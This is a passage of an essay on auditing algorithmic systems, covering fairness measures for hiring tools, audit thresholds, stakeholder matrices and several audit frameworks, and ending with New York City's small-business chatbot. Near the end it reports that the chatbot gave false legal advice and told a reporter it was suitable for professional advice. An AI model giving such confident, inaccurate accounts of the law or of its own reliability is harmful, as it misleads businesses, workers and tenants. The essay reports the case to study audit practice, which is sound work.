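A fixed checklist might contain the item "Tested for bias?" The company could truthfully tick "yes" for every row of that table, but a reader would not learn which measure the company used, what the result was, or whether anyone acted on it.

Real audits can lead to similar claims. Harver, the vendor of the pymetrics hiring tests, published a summary of an outside audit and said it showed that its tools are "fair and unbiased". The evidence in the summary is that men and women, and people of different ethnic backgrounds, have nearly equal chances of advancing. This is useful but covers only selection rates, which would also be nearly equal if applicants were chosen at random.

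To get more than a "yes", the auditor needs facts that only the owner has. Some are easy to supply, such as the number of applicants in each group and the cut-off score. Facts about the people the filter rejected are the hardest to supply. After its interviews, the company in the example would know that 280 of the 345 people it selected were qualified, but not that 70 of the 655 it rejected were qualified too. It therefore could not calculate the 80% figure from its ordinary records, and nobody could tell whether the error rates were equal. An auditor can propose a way to find out, such as interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, but the owner has to carry it out.

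The owner must also explain what it means by "qualified". Suppose the company requires a degree, but 50 of the people in group B it counts as unqualified could do the job without one. If the filter selected five of them, it chose 85 of the 150 capable people in group B, or 57%, compared with 80% in group A. The error rates are no longer equal, although the filter has not changed. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, designed an audit matrix for hiring tools to make assumptions like this one explicit.

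Ratti and Graves discuss a similar case from American health care, an algorithm that used patients' past health spending as a stand-in for their risk of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed it in 2019. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. But people with poor access to care spend less, so it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. An auditor who accepted the owner's use of spending to measure risk would have passed the algorithm.

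ORCAA calls its procedure for this problem Explainable Fairness. The parties first agree on which factors may legitimately affect a decision, and then compare people who are alike in those factors. If they accept qualifications as the company defines them, the invented filter passes, because equally qualified people in both groups have the same chance. The result therefore depends on whether that factor should count as legitimate.

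The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East illustrates this with the FICO credit scores that American mortgage lenders use. Black and Hispanic people have lower scores on average. Lenders would probably argue that the score measures creditworthiness, which they ought to care about. But mortgage payments have long counted towards the score, while rent began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and decades of racist lending have affected who owns a home. The article argues that whether a lender may use the score to explain away a difference in refusals is "a question of ethics and policy, not a math problem".

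In the invented case, the moral choices are what counts as qualified and who should bear the filter's mistakes. Calculation can't settle these choices, so the company owes the public its reasons. It is hard to fully accept the view of Mökander and colleagues that the justification matters more than the choice when one option gives 60 more people from group B an interview and another takes interviews away from 50 qualified people in group A. The reasons also have to be good enough to offer to the people who lose out. If the company keeps the filter as it is, it should at least say why it accepts a ratio of 0.53 and whether it will do anything about how few qualified people apply from group B. The auditor can demand such reasons and criticise weak ones, but should not write them for the company.

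### Thresholds

Somebody has to decide which results are bad enough to require action. HireVue had set its own limits before the audit. According to ORCAA, the company saw no practically significant problem if the ratio was above 0.8, with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It treated a lower ratio as inconclusive if the sample was small, or if the ratio was only slightly too low and other measures were reassuring. Any other result counted as evidence of adverse impact. The company also tested, at the 5% level, whether chance could explain the difference. HireVue would not release an assessment that failed both tests.

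The invented filter would fail badly. Its ratio is 0.53, and a difference of 21 percentage points among 1,000 applicants is about seven standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. A company with HireVue's limits would therefore have to withhold a filter that makes mistakes equally often in both groups. Some people will think this is right and others will think it is absurd, so the owner's statisticians should not set the limit alone. An auditor acting alone could also make the mistake of insisting on a limit that even a perfect filter would not meet.

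In Colorado, the regulator proposed the limits. Under its draft rules, insurers would have to test for differences between races in approvals and prices that were statistically significant and larger than five percentage points. If they found one, they would have to investigate further and perhaps fix the model. Insurers could first adjust for the type and size of the policy and for the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. Gender is therefore both a characteristic that the law protects and a factor that may explain a difference between races. The regulator made this choice, which may be defensible in life insurance, after talking to stakeholders.

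A limit can also be relative. A rule might require action from any company whose gender pay gap exceeds the industry average. Such a rule becomes stricter as the industry improves, but it requires very little of any company if the whole industry performs badly. Slides presented to the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) session list the choice between absolute and relative targets as a step in designing an audit, and add that targets can change over time.

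Auditor and owner should also agree in advance on what happens when a system crosses the limit. The city of Amsterdam built an algorithm, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for fraud investigation. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city found bias in tests and revised the algorithm. When the city tried the revised version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the algorithm. Most private owners would find it harder to scrap a product they had already sold.

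### Evidence and publication

The owner holds nearly all the evidence, but the auditor should decide how much is enough, because an owner who decides alone can hand over only documents that reflect well on the system. If the auditor decides without consulting the owner, however, they may demand data that nobody has collected or that expose applicants' private lives. Mökander and colleagues noted in 2021 that most auditing schemes did not protect users' data from outside auditors.

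Missing data limited the HireVue audit. Application forms often do not ask about disability, religion or national origin, so HireVue could test for bias mainly by gender, age, race and ethnicity. The company had compared native with non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents. It also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment halfway, and it could not tell who had given up before starting. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported the worry that if some groups are less comfortable being interviewed by software, all of the company's data may contain a hidden selection bias. An impact ratio covers only the people who stayed, but the auditor can at least make sure that the report lists such gaps.

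Owners usually control publication, since they hire the auditor and own the data. Mökander and colleagues think that privacy and intellectual property can justify keeping the content of an audit confidential, as long as the procedure is open. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends that the law require owners to disclose key parts of the findings for peer review. The second position is more convincing for hiring tools, because an applicant who knows only that the company followed a procedure still does not know how the system treats people like them.

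An owner who controls publication alone will naturally quote the audit's most favorable sentence, as HireVue did. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the audit, though the company, its critic and ORCAA all agreed that the industry needed to change. Auditors with sole control could reveal trade secrets, and few companies would then let them in. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* acknowledges that publishing its criteria also carries a risk, because companies could reverse-engineer them to game an audit, though it sees no immediate danger.

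The two sides could avoid much of this by agreeing, before the audit begins, on what they will publish whatever the result. This should include at least the principles, the systems left out, the measures and limits, the counts behind each ratio and any point on which auditor and owner still disagree. Public bodies can go further. Amsterdam described its model and published its own analysis of bias in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that, after a public records request, the city also gave journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Outsiders could then check the city's account.

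### The people the system decides about

Whichever row of the table the company and its auditor picked would mostly affect applicants, but nothing in the arrangement so far requires either of them to ask an applicant. The auditor may sincerely try to speak for applicants but could still misjudge their views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic estimates. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

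Affected people also can't object to a system unless they know it is being used to evaluate them. This is one reason *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends notifying them.

In a 2020 book chapter, O'Neil and Hanna Gunn proposed involving affected people through the ethical matrix, the grid that ORCAA used at HireVue. Its rows are groups of people and its columns are the concerns that their representatives raise. Groups with distinct concerns get separate rows. For a hiring algorithm, O'Neil's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* separates older candidates, veterans and people with disabilities. For each cell, the participants consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. They colour the cell red for a serious harm or a broken legal constraint, yellow for a lesser concern and green if there is no concern.

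For example, when a payments company's fraud detector wrongly flags a payment, it freezes an honest customer's account, which is a serious problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company. When it misses a fraud, the company loses money, but other customers hardly care. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference in how each error affects customers and the company.

The grid would also have helped with the invented hiring filter, which rejects 20 of the 100 qualified people in group B. If the company selects 60 more people from that group, all of them unqualified, the group's total rises to 180 and the company meets the four-fifths rule, but the same 20 people still get no interview. The company could instead have selected all 100 qualified people and 80 unqualified ones, with the same total and the same ratio of 0.8. Someone speaking for qualified applicants from group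 B would see the difference at once, while someone who looked only at the ratio would miss it.

The idea came from food ethics, where the bioethicist Ben Mepham devised a matrix with fixed columns for well-being, autonomy and justice, and standard rows that include animals and the environment. Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, found it very useful for uncovering facts that people would otherwise overlook. They mention a hormone that raises both cows' milk yield and their risk of udder infection. According to a European Commission report, animal welfare does not seem to have figured in the American decision on the hormone. Using a matrix with a row for animals would have required someone to consider it.

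In O'Neil and Gunn's version, the participants choose the columns instead. This brings in concerns that no expert would have listed, but gives the participants fewer reminders of people who are absent. O'Neil admits that the judgements are subjective and would probably differ with different participants. After the chatbot Tessa gave harmful diet advice to people with eating disorders, ORCAA's staff sketched a matrix for it and argued that an audit could have prevented the failure. But they were working in hindsight and imagined the participants' concerns themselves, so the sketch is weak evidence that a real audit would have caught the problem.

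A more basic limit, according to Schroeder and Palmer, is that the matrix does not help people weigh the facts it turns up. They considered three ways to do this. Counting the cells for and against a technology ignores how serious each one is. Ranking the principles in advance would favour one moral theory over the others, and people would never agree on the ranking. That left discussion among the stakeholders, followed by a majority vote if necessary. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) likewise describes the tool as an aid to democratic deliberation and "not a substitute" for it. But somebody has to decide who may vote, and a small group with a grave complaint can easily lose.

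At HireVue, ORCAA consulted more widely than auditors usually do, but the advocacy groups it interviewed only helped find the facts and had no part in ranking the concerns. One of the groups, Integrate Advisors, had reviewed interview questions for HireVue before the audit, so it was not a complete outsider. The interviews still made a difference. For example, the task lists cover applicants who opt out, whom a test of pass rates would have missed. HireVue also added a video that shows how the games work and arranged free practice assessments through college career centres. A better audit would also have let the groups see and contest the ranking before it became final.

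Ratti and Graves propose starting instead from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a person values. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities she considers essential to human dignity, including health. Ratti and Graves regard an AI tool as ethically controversial if it harms such capabilities, even if it is legal.

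Whether a tool expands a capability depends on conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that let people use it. A bicycle greatly extends what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. An auditor should therefore ask which conditions people need before they can benefit from a tool, and how its designers have allowed for them.

Their main example is an imaginary company that uses AI to choose diabetes patients for deliveries of healthy meals. The designers may assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients do not. They may also exclude scanned records because of their many gaps and errors, and so miss patients from underserved areas. In hiring, some of the concerns ORCAA heard were about conversion factors, though not under that name. People who are less used to technology might struggle with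 the games, and people with speech disorders might find the video recording disconcerting.

Ratti and Graves turn this into an internal audit with four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the tool.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that bear on conversion factors, using terms that the internal auditor has chosen with other experts.
3. Internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, analyse the results.
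4. The auditors discuss their analysis with the developers, perhaps in a workshop, with the aim of improving the design.

The approach leads to better questions than "is the tool fair?", and it can expose a bad definition before anyone calculates a ratio. It helps less with setting thresholds because, as Ratti and Graves concede, it is unclear how much of each capability people must have. They illustrate the procedure with an invented case and do not test it on a real one.

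Given the objection about third parties, the bigger weakness is that none of the four steps includes patients. The company's ethicists would work out what patients need, and they could guess as badly as the people in the welfare study did. The company could invite patients to the workshop, but by then the developers would already have built a first version of the tool. Patients would have more influence if the company consulted them while it was still deciding what the tool was for.

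## Procedures that proceed in rounds

An audit procedure is iterative if its findings change both the system and the questions the auditor asks in the next round. After ORCAA's audit, HireVue changed its system to let the algorithm score very short answers. The procedure would have been iterative if ORCAA had also added a question to a later audit, such as whether applicants who say "I don't know" get any further than they did when a human scored them. The annual audits under Local Law 144 are repeated but not iterative, because the auditor calculates the same ratios every year regardless of the previous results.

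Auditors have good reason to revise the questions between audits, because a repair can cause a new fault that the old questions don't cover, and the system and its users change. But an auditor who measures different things each year can't tell whether the system has improved. The safest course is to keep the old questions and add new ones, although this makes each audit longer and more expensive than the last.

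### Where an audit can enter a system's life

Mökander and Axente list eleven "intervention points", where decisions are likely to shape how a system behaves. Seven mainly concern the organisation: its statement of values, code of conduct, ethics boards, stakeholder consultation, staff training, incentives, and channels for reporting problems. The other four concern the system itself: its development, its deployment and redesign, periodic audits, and monitoring of its outputs.

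The auditor asks different questions at each point. When a company states its values, the auditor can ask how the system's behaviour reflects them. The auditor also looks at what the company rewards. If a hiring company pays bonuses only for accurate predictions, its data scientists have little reason to spend a month addressing disparities between ethnic groups. During development, the auditor asks which trade-offs the designers made and why. Once the system is in use, the auditor asks whether anything raises an alarm when its decisions fall outside a range the company set in advance.

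Many companies already have ethics boards, training and complaint channels, so Mökander and Axente want audits to connect these rather than add another layer of management. They don't prescribe a procedure. In their view, which questions to ask and how much documentation is enough depend on the case.

Feedback from each round informs the next. Some comes from people who question or appeal against a decision, and the rest from engineers who trace unwanted behaviour to the data, the system's design or the way people use the results. If a hiring tool passes few older applicants, the cause could be unrepresentative training data, a badly chosen job requirement or one employer's cut-off score. The auditor would have to question different people next in each case.

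An auditor who starts while the owner is still deciding what the system is for can stop a bad idea before the owner spends much money on it, but has no outputs to test. Once the system is in use, the auditor can test plenty of outputs, but the owner has already spent the money and customers may depend on the product. ORCAA audited HireVue at this later stage, which may be why its task lists dealt with repairs and not with whether anyone should use software to score video interviews.

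### An internal audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), published two years before *Outsider Oversight*, sets out a five-stage audit for a company to run on its own product before launch. Everyone who wrote it except Raji worked at Google. The auditors are employees, so they can examine training data and early versions of a model.

An invented consultancy with two clients illustrates the stages. One client runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when people smile. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

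During scoping, the product team confirms which principles it intends to follow and gives the auditors a document that sets out what the product must do. The auditors hardly touch the system at this stage. They look at similar products, ask whom this one would affect and how, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

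In the **mapping** stage, the auditors record who did what on the project and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. The photo booth could fail autistic people, or people from cultures in which nobody smiles for a formal picture. The screening tool could break up a family by raising a false alarm, or leave a child in danger by missing a case. The interviews should also reveal which of those two errors the engineers chose to avoid, since that choice depends on their values.

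**Collecting artefacts.** The auditors go through a checklist of documents the product team should already have. A "model card" describes how a model performs and what it is for, and a "datasheet" describes where a dataset came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes write it themselves or make the team write it. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

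In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs that they expect to cause the failures on their list. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely and how severe it is. The tests show that the smile detector works less well for some groups. Tests differ greatly between products, so the framework does not specify what they contain.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and draw up a plan with the engineers to reduce the main risks. The booth company could train the detector on more varied faces and ask customers to opt in. The consultancy might postpone or cancel the child abuse tool.

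The procedure has no sixth stage for follow-up. Raji and colleagues rely instead on the plan and on a "design history file", an idea from the medical device industry. The file collects the documents so that someone can later reconstruct the decisions. They also recommend that auditors update the list of failures after testing and further test products already on the market. A second round could start from all this, but both stories end with the decision whether to go ahead, without a later check on whether the booth recognises more people's smiles.

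The owner's staff have less influence over the method here than in the 2021 account by Mökander and colleagues. They supply facts and documents and help write the plan of repairs, but the auditors choose the tests. Raji and colleagues also argue for keeping the procedure fixed, citing surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results. A fixed procedure still allows tests made for one case, as long as the order of work and the required documents stay the same, but this evidence counts against letting an owner renegotiate the procedure in every round.

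### Scenarios and a mixed team

Z-Inspection brings outsiders into the assessment. Roberto Zicari and colleagues introduced it in *Z-Inspection®* (2021) and believed it was the first process for assessing trustworthy AI in practice. It uses the European Commission's expert guidelines for trustworthy AI as its baseline. These set seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability (*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, 2024).

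The process has three phases: Set Up, Assess and Resolve. In Set Up, the inspectors check that the preconditions for an assessment are met and form a multidisciplinary team that works with the system's owners, according to Swiss Digital Initiative's *Everybody talks about trustworthy AI*. In Assess, the team examines the owners' claims and the evidence for them. It also analyses how people would use the system, matches the ethical issues it finds to the principles, and verifies them, as *E-LENS* (2025) describes. In Resolve, the team addresses the issues and recommends how to keep the system ethically sound, according to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026).

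The team relies heavily on the scenarios to find ethical issues and to find tensions, where serving one principle means neglecting another. *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Zicari, Amann and colleagues, 2022) calls the scenarios "socio-technical" because they cover the people around a system as well as the technology.

A tool for Copenhagen's emergency line is a good example of what a scenario can add. The tool predicts from a call whether the patient has had a cardiac arrest, in which case the dispatcher should tell the caller to start chest compressions. Every minute without compressions reduces the chance of resuscitation, and dispatchers recognise only about 75% of cases, according to *To explain or not to explain?*. In a test described in *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems*, the tool recognised 84.1% of arrests and dispatchers 72.5%,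 but the tool correctly dismissed slightly fewer of the other calls, 97.3% against 98.8%.

That last difference, though small, matters because fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls do. The tool recognises 84 of them and the dispatchers 72 or 73. The tool also wrongly flags about 267 of the other 9,900 calls, while the dispatchers wrongly flag about 119. So the tool finds about 12 more arrests but raises about 150 more false alarms, and roughly three quarters of its alarms are false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool also gave no reasons for its predictions. Following one dispatcher through one call in a scenario would soon bring up the question of what to do when the tool flags an arrest and the dispatcher disagrees, which the accuracy figures alone would not raise.

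The experts also have to agree with one another. Mökander regards this as a key feature of Z-Inspection, because the shared list of requirements gives people from different backgrounds a structured way to reach agreement. In the Copenhagen example, a doctor might worry that dispatchers will ignore alarms they can't understand, and a lawyer might worry that nobody could explain a fatal mistake afterwards. Both can file their concerns under transparency and discuss them as one issue. The list helps less with the tension between false alarms and recognised arrests, because people who agree that false alarms matter may still disagree about how many to accept in exchange for 12 more recognised arrests.

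A medical project in Korea used Z-Inspection earlier in a system's life. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the project's tool, which predicts type 2 diabetes from a polygenic risk score, a sum of the small effects of many genetic variants. The process helped the developers check their first design decisions against the European guidelines, mainly through discussion across disciplines. The paper contrasts this with static ethical checklists and says that an inspection exposes the inspectors' assumptions to evaluation as well as the developers'. That goes further than most audit procedures, in which only the owner has to defend anything. It would also give inspectors a reason to revise their questions before the first round is over.

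### A graded review by outsiders

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University publish a procedure that other reviewers could use, including the interview questions, grading rules and a report template. They call it "assurance" because they associate "audit" with judging a finished system and punishing its faults. They want reviewers to examine the process too, return throughout the system's life, and be constructive. In effect, the procedure combines a process audit with a technical audit. By "third party" they mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a paid contractor like ORCAA would qualify.

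The reviewer first identifies named individuals in six roles:

- Leaders set the organisation's goals.
- Designers turn those goals into a technical problem.
- Developers prepare the data and train the model.
- Deployers test the system in practice and fit it into existing work.
- End-users act on its output.
- Members of affected communities, or people who speak for them, live with the results.

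One person can have several roles. The owner has to make these people available, and if nobody can say who was responsible for a decision, the auditors have already learned something.

The reviewer then interviews each of them about the stages of the system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. A grid of roles and stages shows which stages to question each role about more closely. Everyone gets some general questions, such as what a person in their role ought to ask at that stage and what they would change. Other questions depend on the role. Leaders explain which alternatives without AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Deployers explain how they worked out who would benefit and who would suffer. Affected people get only a few questions, mainly about how the model could affect them and how they can make themselves heard.

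Meanwhile, the owner hands over the data, the code, the models and any documentation. The reviewer needs these to judge the quality of the result, because the interviews only show how people worked.

The reviewer then uses the maturity matrix, a table that describes good and bad practice on 41 topics. The reviewer rates each topic twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as Lagging (1), Basic (2), Intermediate (3) or Industry-Leading (4). One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. The process is Lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and Industry-Leading if the team has thought this through and won approval for its plan. The outcome is Lagging if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect. A team can therefore score 4 for process and 1 for outcome on the same topic.

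The last step turns these 82 ratings into a report with an overall grade and a grade for each stage. Grade 1 means that the reviewer did not get enough access to judge. Grade 2 means that the system falls short of baseline expectations, grade 3 that it meets them without evidence of best practice, and grade 4 that it follows best practice. If the reviewer can rate everything and m is the lowest of the 82 ratings, the rules amount to:

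overall grade = the smaller of m + 1 and 4

If the reviewer can't rate even one topic for lack of access, the overall grade is 1.

One advantage of this strict rule is that an owner cannot make up for having no plan to deal with harm by keeping excellent records. But oddly, a system with 81 Industry-Leading ratings and one Lagging gets a 2, while a system rated Basic throughout gets a 3. The grade is also very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks an adequate topic as Lagging 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake in 82 ratings is 1 − 0.99^82, or about 56%, so more than half of all adequate systems would get a 2.

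The rule is too lenient on stakeholder engagement, one of the matrix's topics. A top grade of 4 requires every rating to be at least Intermediate, and a team reaches Intermediate on this topic by involving "most" of the relevant groups. A company could apparently earn a 4 by talking to its leaders, designers, developers, deployers and end-users, without ever speaking to the people the system makes decisions about.

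The report also contains recommendations, which the reviewer takes from the description of the next level up in the matrix. The owner therefore knows in advance what a better rating requires. This is fair, but it carries the usual risk that people will work towards the wording of the matrix. Ideally, the reviewer visits after each stage of the system's life. At the next visit, the reviewer checks whether the owner has carried out the recommendations. If not, the reviewer finds out what got in the way and revises the advice.

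### The two pilots

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, and the firm had already decommissioned it. They interviewed four employees: a leader, a designer, a developer, and someone who was both developer and deployer. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people about it: three end-users, a leader, and three people who had each worked as designer, developer and deployer. The interviews lasted one to two hours.

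The researchers revised their materials as they went. They drafted the maturity matrix from the first interviews and earlier reviews of similar tools. When they applied the matrix to the document tagger, they found that their interview questions had missed things about certain roles and stages, so they filled those gaps before starting on the housing tool. The published questions for leaders include an optional one about why the leaders began work on a system for homelessness, presumably left over from the second pilot.

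The interviews at the private firm uncovered a project that probably should never have started. The project's leader said the firm built the document tagger because it wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, and that there was little evidence the idea was technically feasible. The team did not adequately consult the employees whose work the tool was meant to support. The designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users disliked the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

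An end-user at the housing agency wanted to know the model's downstream effects but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and people struggled to remember old decisions. The same end-user found some questions so remote from daily work that they doubted their answers were useful, and thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. This is a serious problem because the procedure includes those people as one of its six roles.

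Kim and colleagues conclude that reviewers with limited money should get involved while the owner is still deciding whether to build the system. The document tagger case supports this, since one conversation with the intended users might have saved the firm the whole cost. But it is a single case, and studying only a failed project makes early warnings look more valuable than they would if the researchers had also studied a successful one.

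They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance: three from large financial companies, two lawyers from a car manufacturer and the director of a non-profit. Each gave an opinion after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework complete and easy to learn, but they disagreed about the risk of mistakes. Two expected few problems, while three worried about the reviewers' skills, inconsistent judgements or not knowing in advance what information they would need. One of these three said that errors could be "quite severe". One expert found the framework too general, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such a review, because internal teams usually know the business and the system better. Both lawyers wanted a continuing partnership between reviewer and owner,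 in which the owner commits to improving.

These opinions are useful, but they are predictions by people who had not used the framework. The researchers found the six experts through their own professional network and referrals, so they may be friendlier to the idea than most.

The pilots tested less than the full procedure. The researchers conducted interviews but did not collect the data, model results or documentation, so they could not properly check the outcomes. Under their own grading rule, a review with so little access would get a 1. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, even though the housing tool helps to decide who gets assistance. The questions changed only when the researchers moved to a different system. They did not return to see whether either organisation had changed anything, so the repeat visit that would make the procedure iterative for an owner remains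 untested.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their evidence exploratory. It is still more than most tools for responsible AI have. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that about two thirds came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. But members of the research team ran the pilots themselves, and they did not compare their method with a simpler one. Without using a matrix, two outsiders might have heard the same account by asking the document tagger's staff what had gone wrong.

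The funding also matters a little here. It came from the accounting firm PwC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Carnegie Mellon itself. PwC was already developing AI assurance for its clients when Mökander and Axente wrote in 2021, so it could profit if third-party reviews became standard. Someone without a stake in the framework should run the next test, though the funding is no reason to dismiss the findings.

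### Recording choices as developers make them

The people at the housing agency had trouble remembering why earlier teams had made their choices. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) proposes placing an observer with the developers to avoid this problem. Wu argues that ethics-based audits usually start from principles chosen in advance and begin after the developers have finished, when interviews and official documents leave out the options the team rejected and the reasons. The criticism about timing applies less to the frameworks by Raji and Kim, whose auditors are meant to come in before launch, but both frameworks still depend on what people remember and write down.

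Software teams already keep audit trails. Version control programs, for example, record each change to the code, but they don't show who argued for the change or what else was possible. In an "ethnographic audit trail", a social scientist or ethicist works inside the lab and writes this down as it happens. The observer starts without a fixed list of values to look for. The owner mainly contributes access to meetings, code and colleagues.

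Wu spent October to December 2023 with the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. The lab was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences, and first had to decide what a summary should contain. It asked a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided the answers into key points and supporting facts. An experienced reporter at the foundation cared only about what was new compared with earlier years, so the lab also started working on identifying what was new. Wu does not say so, but a summary that favours novelty could easily bury the concerns of a small country that makes the same plea every year. An auditor who read only the finished code would struggle to find out where that preference came from.

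Another episode involved a chatbot that answered questions about the conferences by searching for passages with a similar meaning. The lab's manager worried that it ignored the passages' context. A statement by Donald Trump, for instance, represents the official American position if he was president at the time and a personal opinion if he wasn't. The manager treated this as a performance issue, although it could also have misled users about a country's policy. The lab had already added a button that shows the passages behind each answer so that users can check it.

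Wu concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical. That seems too strong for minor decisions such as naming a file, and it doesn't help an observer decide what to write down. Wu recognises this difficulty and says that observers would need enough experience with developers and code to tell important changes from minor ones. They would also need to be useful to the lab, since Wu found that labs give more access to people with more programming skill. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation during the research and wrote a script that specified what the system should extract from a panel discussion, which influenced the product under observation.

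The three months at the foundation show that an observer can find out things that documents leave out. Nobody has yet tested the audit trail as a method, so it is unclear whether an auditor could use the notes to reach a better judgement. An audit trail would also be expensive, and Wu therefore recommends it for fields where development is new, fast or high-stakes, such as health care and humanitarian aid.

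| Procedure | Who sets the questions | What changes between rounds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit before launch | The company's own auditors, using its principles and a list of possible failures | The product, the list of failures and the tests | Interviews, product and data documents, test results |
| Z-Inspection | A team from several disciplines, working with the owner | The issues, the recommendations and the assumptions of both sides | The owner's claims and their support, scenarios, expert judgement |
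| Graded outside review | The reviewer, who adapts a standard set of questions to each role | The owner's tasks and the reviewer's advice | Interviews in six roles, data, code, models and documents |
| Ethnographic audit trail | An observer in the lab, without a list in advance | What the observer looks for and how people interpret the principles | Notes, recordings, meetings and code from the whole period |

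Z-Inspection comes closest to having the auditor and owner work out the method together. In the internal audit and the graded review, the owner's staff mostly provide facts and make repairs. That role is probably enough for a first round. By the second round, the owner knows which questions caused trouble and has a motive to call them irrelevant, which they sometimes are. An auditor could let the owner propose new questions at any time, but drop an old question only after giving a reason in the report and asking it one last time.

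## What counts as the context when one model has many uses

The procedures described so far suit systems with a known purpose, such as ranking applicants or allocating housing. One expert doubted that the 2026 maturity matrix would suit general-purpose AI, and the same doubt applies to any method that auditors fit to a context. A large language model generates text in response to almost any request, so it can check spelling in one product and help to diagnose patients in another. The company that trains the model often doesn't build those products, and the company that builds a product may not offer it to the public. The auditor has to decide which use to examine, and then which of several owners to develop the method with.

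### A city chatbot with several owners

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer small businesses' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the company Nuvalence worked on it with the city's Department of Small Business Services. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the bot told reporters that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two answers were wrong, and the third was wrong in all but rare circumstances.

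Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the city left the bot online and warned users not to treat its responses as professional advice. When a reporter then asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A new mayor later called the bot "functionally unusable". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) gives the reported cost of its foundations as nearly $600,000 and says the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

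The city had promised information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. If the bot worked that way, it may have given the wrong answer about tips because the model ignored a correct page, because the software around the model never found the page, or because no such page existed. An auditor could give the model the rule on tips and repeat the question. If the answer is still wrong, the auditor needs to talk to the model's supplier. If the answer is now right, the auditor's next step is to ask whoever built the search whether any page states the rule. If none does, only the city can write one.

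Assuming a typical division of labour, the auditor could share out the questions like this:

| Question | Whom to work with | What they can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model invent rules even when it has the right page? | Microsoft, as supplier | Test results, known limits, notice of new versions |
| Which pages reach the model, and what happens if none fits? | Nuvalence, as integrator | Search settings, instructions to the model, logs |
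| What do businesses ask, and which wrong answers would lead them to break the law? | The city department | Past enquiries, complaints, legal staff |
| Who loses from a wrong answer? | Workers and tenants | Their experience with employers and landlords |
| How many errors are too many, and who switches the bot off? | The city, before launch | A limit and a named official |

Auditors can easily overlook the question of who loses, because workers and tenants are not the bot's users. A waiter whose employer keeps the tips may never have heard of the bot. An auditor who surveyed only users might find them fairly satisfied, since an employer who is told they can keep the tips has little reason to complain.

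The bot was also inconsistent. It told a tenant lawyer that New Yorkers cannot withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs. The Markup asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got answers drastically different from the one the lawyer received. An auditor therefore learns little from a single trial. If a bot gets a question wrong one time in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 10% chance of noticing, and must ask 22 times to raise that chance to about 90% (1 − 0.9^22). The reporters suspected that someone was changing the bot while they tested it, so an auditor would also need the supplier and integrator to disclose every update.

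### Audits at three layers

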